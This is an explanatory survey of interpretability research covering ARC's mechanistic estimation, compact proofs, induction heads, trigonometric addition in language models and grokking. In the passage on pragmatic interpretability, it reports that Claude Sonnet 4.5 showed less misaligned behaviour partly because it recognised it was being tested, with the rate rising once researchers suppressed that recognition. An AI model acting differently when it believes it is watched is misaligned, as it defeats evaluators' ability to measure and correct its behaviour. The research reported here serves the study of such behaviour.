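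When only two inputs are non-zero, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable. Once that pattern is known, ReLU acts linearly, so Keane could combine the remaining steps into a single linear operation. But this operation is different for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Neither attempt yields an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them, and working out how often the other eight numbers cause a mistake.

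ARC has moved to a simpler case, networks with random weights. If the input to a ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, we can calculate the neuron's average output, σ/√(2π) or about 0.4σ, without running it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to a whole network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. At each layer, they track the neurons' averages, how the neurons vary together and, for greater precision, how far their values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

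For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rare outputs, which seldom appear in samples. ARC is particularly interested in these cases because a dangerous behaviour might also be rare.

These methods get worse as networks get deeper, and training adds structure that random weights lack. When ARC announced a public contest on random networks in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as hard to produce "even for tiny models".

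A low error in the contest doesn't necessarily reflect understanding. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), one of the entries, reports a mean squared error about 2.7 times lower than that of the reference sampling method. The entry runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, so it improves on random sampling without analysing how a particular network works. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* accordingly favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

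### Proofs instead of estimates

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of how a model works to prove guarantees about its performance. They trained one-layer transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Across 151 seeds, the average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

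A calculation on the weights gives a minimum accuracy, as in the later proofs for networks that combine reorderings. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations this calculation takes. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the explanation to different degrees. They also estimated how many dimensions of the network's behaviour each version leaves unexplained, meaning how many values one would still have to read off the network.

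| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Avoid trying every set of three numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder handling of worst cases | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The second proof uses the fact that attention averages over the numbers in the input. For example, the network must be right on [10, 40, 25, 30] if it is right on simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as [10, 40, 10, 30] and [25, 40, 25, 30]. Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation.

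The shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score for even numbers and subtracts 10 for odd ones, while another does the reverse. The total is always zero, but adding the two worst cases gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

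The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number attended to. In these transformers, that direction was typically about 620 times as strong as the next. Among proofs of the same type, which are similar in length, the guarantee tended to be higher when that direction was more dominant. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that an explanation leaves out something important.

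*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method can test any explanation of a network's causal steps, no matter how researchers found it, and that the method favors accurate, simple explanations.

The main obstacle is small errors with no recognisable pattern. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices behind attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, takes a similar approach.

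The same explanation can score very differently on the two standards. A guarantee of 70.2% accuracy is almost 30 percentage points off as an estimate of the actual 99.92%, and testing ten random inputs would usually come closer. But ruling out an accuracy below 70% with certainty by testing would require trying at least 70% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

### Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

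Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. ARC therefore considers fully understanding AlgZoo's small networks practically a prerequisite for ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain entire language models. ARC thinks researchers have spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding extremely complex ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, used to pursue complete reverse-engineering but no longer does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that this goal still seems far off, while incomplete explanations have already been useful. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Without needing a full account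 of the model, researchers partly suppressed this recognition by changing the model's internal numerical values, and the rate rose to about 8%.

The team now wants researchers to measure progress on practical tasks that stand in for a safety goal, a position Nanda (2025) also defended in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It regrets spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's internal values into interpretable features. The team had judged them by how closely they reconstructed those values, but could not tell how much a slightly smaller error mattered. ARC also wants a measurable target, but its target is a prediction about the whole network.

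Leo Gao defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to decide between explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging interpretability by practical results favours whatever improves the chosen measure, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop and concedes that it might succeed with more time and investment.

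AlgZoo offers some support to both sides. If researchers can't explain a 432-parameter network, claims to fully understand a language model are premature, as ARC says. But the methods that worked for networks with 10 and 32 parameters failed at 432, which makes the pragmatists' doubts about explaining models with billions of parameters reasonable. ARC responds that people should not have to find explanations by hand. It wants an algorithm that produces mechanistic estimates automatically, and accepts that "interpretability" may then be the wrong word, because the estimates could be accurate without being readable.

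In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes this as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He puts the odds below even that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

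## Whether the findings hold in large language models

Researchers can't yet calculate a language model's accuracy from its weights, but they can check whether findings from small networks hold in large ones, and some do. Models with billions of parameters contain a copying mechanism first worked out in two-layer networks, and they represent numbers as points on circles. The uniqueness problem from the XOR networks also appears, at least in the circuits found in GPT-2. The evidence that grokking occurs in large models is much weaker.

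### Copying in two steps

Researchers call the copying mechanism an induction head. Its discoverers worked out the details in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then looked for it in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These models learn from ordinary text, which follows no fully known rule, but if a random string of tokens appears twice, the correct prediction for every token in the second copy is known.

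Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, two attention heads in different layers work together:

1. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the later head looks for a position that records "Mrs" as the previous token. It finds "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

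This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it, because the later head needs the earlier head's result.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with multiple layers, induction heads appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, improved in the same window. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4, the correct token typically gets a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

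The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at repeating "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test the link between induction heads and in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could combine information from the current and previous tokens when computing attention. Induction heads could then form without a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change showed the same jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

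"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no removal experiments for its largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and only about 15 checkpoints per run. It found that some heads that copied random strings could also match more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, and directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that such heads contribute broadly to in-context learning, but other heads that combine information across layers could have formed at the same time and been responsible for much of it.

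### What induction heads do in larger models

Later studies ran the missing removal experiments. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy on synthetic token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

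Induction heads matter less in few-shot learning, where a model has to infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Adding such an output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples.

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving ten worked examples in each prompt. Induction heads and function-vector heads tend to score highly on each other's tests, so they removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing the function-vector heads reduced it considerably.

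Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' own measure in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same division in a standard model and in two variants, one that gains layers during training and one that reuses its layers.

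Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and found none that changed in the other direction. They suspect that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism, but they didn't test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

Copying depends on MLPs as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small language models it examines, but switching off the MLP in the same layer as the strongest head reduced copying by a similar amount to switching off the head, or more. In a 70-million-parameter model, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head.

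*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) extends the architectural test to models with 1.7 billion parameters by adding a component that copies directly from the context. Models with this component copied better but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. As in the earlier test, changing how easily a model could copy changed which heads it learned.

### Predicting when they form

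The training configuration largely determines when induction heads appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added existing models with up to 7 billion. They found that

updates needed ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads forward in updates and delay them in tokens.

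Model size made no significant difference, and predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986. This supports the use of small controlled training runs, because a small model can predict the timing in a much larger one.

Induction heads form only when copying earlier tokens helps predict the text. None formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the sequences contained a naturally repeated pair of tokens. In text with more repeats, the heads became stronger but did not appear significantly earlier.

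Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal copying task. The time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the sequence length. The same copying mechanism emerged in Aoyama and colleagues' language models, but there longer sequences reduced the number of updates needed, and the number of tokens grew only as C^0.38, where C is the sequence length. One likely reason is that longer passages of ordinary text contain more repeats to learn from.

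### Waves in language-model addition

Language models also represent numbers with waves, although ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as modular addition does. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly. Its strongest fast waves repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers.

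For 15 + 93, a wave of period 10 peaks at every number ending in 8, including 98, 108 and 118. Slower waves peak near 108 but are too imprecise to single it out alone. Combined with the period-10 wave, they identify 108 as the answer.

Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves or the fast ones, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent:

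| Layers affected | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The model's mistakes fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model often got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it usually missed by less than 6.

This filter works on the scores of all possible answers to one question. It doesn't average over different questions, so it can't fill in missing answers the way Janati and colleagues showed for lookup tables.

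The waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on addition alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy without the high-frequency waves, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch. The smaller model reached 100% on all five seeds when it used fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model.

Small networks do learn such waves from scratch when they are trained on modular addition. The difference may be that a network can get close to an ordinary sum by estimating its size, but such an estimate doesn't help when the numbers wrap around.

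### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. They used all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They described the values that represent a number a as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

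The waves go round in circles while a itself increases steadily, which gives the shape of a helix, like a coiled spring.

To test this description, they inserted the values for one number while the model was processing another. For example, one can run the model on 20 + 35, insert the values for 47 in place of those for 20, and measure how much the score of 82 rises. The table shows the average rise in GPT-J at the layer where each kind of insertion worked best:

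| Inserted values | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The model's actual values | 8.34 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 |
| Fitted circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The directions in which the values vary most | 6.13 |
| Fitted polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the actual values. It does worse on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it scored 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the directions of greatest variation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

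In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Inserting the outputs of 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of inserting all of them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only the most important 1% of the MLP neurons and set the rest to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance.

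The language models' overall method matches the trigonometric one that Nanda and colleagues found in small transformers. The frequencies in the small transformers varied with the random seed, whereas the language models' periods fit the decimal system. The language models also represent numbers along a straight line, which Nanda and colleagues did not find and which helps with sums that don't wrap around.

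Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Finding a helix for the sum is not enough to identify the Clock, because the Pizza method also produces waves in a + b. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

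The two studies differ on the role of attention. Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers supply most of the precise last-digit information in GPT-2-XL, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the adding in GPT-J. These results may be compatible, since some late attention heads in GPT-J pass the finished sum to the output.

### The case against grokking's practical importance

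Grokking may be confined to artificial conditions. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that it is not a practical concern for people who train frontier models. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. When they wrote, attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed, and experiments on other kinds of data had produced it by greatly enlarging the starting weights. One of those experiments produced the delay on handwritten digits that Chou and colleagues call spurious.

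They see little value in explaining grokking for its own sake but think grokking can be used to test general theories of learning. One of their examples is Prieto and colleagues' work on numerical problems in the loss.

Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study of modular addition, is proud of that work but later wrote that people often overrate it. He thinks the specific algorithm and the explanation of grokking get too much attention. He sees its main achievement as proving that researchers can work out a non-trivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network's weights, and also credits it with drawing people into mechanistic interpretability. But he points out that a small model and a clean task made the analysis unusually easy, that some details of even this network remained unexplained, and that real models are far more complicated.

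Nanda originally connected grokking to large models through phase changes, his term for sudden gains in an ability during training. His example from language models was the formation of induction heads. On this view, limited data and strong weight decay turn a phase change into grokking, because the network can fit its training examples before the sudden gain occurs. Phase changes could then be common in large models even if grokking is rare.

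### Delays during pretraining

Pretraining uses most text only once, so there is no clear stage at which a language model has fitted its training set but still fails on held-out data. To look for grokking, researchers have to build substitutes for the training and held-out sets.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of factual or commonsense questions.

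Different groups of texts reached a stable loss at different times, and accuracy on similar test questions rose later. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later. Performance did not rise all at once after the model had memorised the whole training set. Li and colleagues call this pattern local grokking.

Grouping the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly weakens the result, because each group's accuracy had to rise by about that checkpoint. "Memorised" is also a loose term here, because a model can have a low loss on text it hasn't read yet.

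They also found that the model's internal computation kept changing after the loss had levelled off. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks in every layer. Over time, different texts took more similar routes, and this similarity correlated strongly with test performance. The similarity could be used to measure progress without test questions, although a correlation over ten checkpoints doesn't show that the routes cause the improvement.

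In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the gains came from pretraining, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out set in the usual sense. They trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, for 2,000 updates and tested whether the models gave a higher probability to correct sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to incorrect versions, such as the same sentence with "this sketches".

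An example counted as exposed if its key phrase, in either the correct or the incorrect version, appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed examples before unexposed ones, typically 300 to 600 updates earlier. Random splits of the examples into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays.

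These five patterns were selected from 67 sets of examples. Only six sets met the requirements for the test, and Muckatira and colleagues dropped one because it showed no delay. Phrases that occur in ordinary text may also be easier because their words are more common, and the random groups can't rule this out. The exposure label includes phrases that first appeared after the model had passed 80%. The delay may therefore reflect familiarity with common words more than a switch from memorising to a general rule.

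It is also far shorter than the delay in Power and colleagues' million-update division run.

### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if it learns many abilities suddenly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) demonstrated this with one network that learned 64 two-bit parity tasks, some of which appeared in training much more often than others. The loss on each task dropped sharply, generally earlier for the more frequent tasks. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task.

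Their theory predicts the order from

time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty / share of examples that need it

The difficulty depends on what the network already knows. In another experiment, 32 tasks each combined a parity of their own with one that all of them shared. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. This produces a staircase, which one can calculate in bits, where a coin-flip guess costs 1 bit:

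| What the network knows | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| Only how often each answer occurs | 0.81 bits |
| The task's own parity | 0.5 bits |
| Both parities | 0 bits |

The task's own parity determines the answer when it is 0 but leaves two equally likely answers when it is 1, so the average loss from using that parity alone is half a bit. In the experiment, the loss on one task levelled off near half a bit and fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

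The mix of tasks could also change whether the network built on a simpler task to learn the tasks that depended on it. When the dependent tasks appeared only 1.1 times as often as the simpler one, the network learned the simpler one first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of them directly.

With enough skills, the steps can even produce the smooth power laws that describe how language models improve with size. Suppose that the share of examples needing the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(1+α), and that each missing skill costs about the same on the examples that need it. After the network has learned the K most common skills, the remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to

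K^−α

With α = 1, learning twice as many skills halves that loss. Minniti and colleagues assume this distribution of skills rather than measuring it in language.

Real pretraining curves partly fit this picture. In Muckatira and colleagues' models, training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical patterns improved at different times. Induction heads improve predictions for so many tokens that their formation is visible in the overall loss. But many gradual improvements could also add up to a smooth curve, so researchers need to measure abilities separately to tell whether each improved suddenly or gradually.

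### Muon's features beyond arithmetic

On small arithmetic tasks, Muon spread a network's features over many more frequencies than AdamW did. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in larger networks. They trained language models with 124 and 354 million parameters, and image classifiers with 11 and 22 million. They tuned each optimiser's learning rate separately and gave every version of a model the same amount of training. They used SGD only for the image classifiers because it doesn't train this kind of language model well.

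Effective rank measures how widely features are spread. It is roughly the number of equally strong directions that would give the same spread. Averaged over the layers, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in the smaller language model. In the larger image classifier, a transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

The Muon-trained language models were also better at predicting text with typing errors, whether letters were missing, added, swapped or replaced by those on neighbouring keys. They kept their lead after Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three sets of instructions, using Adam each time. Both image classifiers had the best average accuracy on damaged images when trained with Muon, although SGD did slightly better on two of the four types of damage in the smaller classifier.

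Muon's advantage over Adam may come partly from faster learning. Ruan and colleagues cite evidence that Muon trains nearly twice as fast, so a Muon model may be better at its task after the same amount of training. They proved that Muon still separates the right answer from the others more clearly than Adam when both have the same loss, but only for a one-layer linear classifier with simplified inputs.
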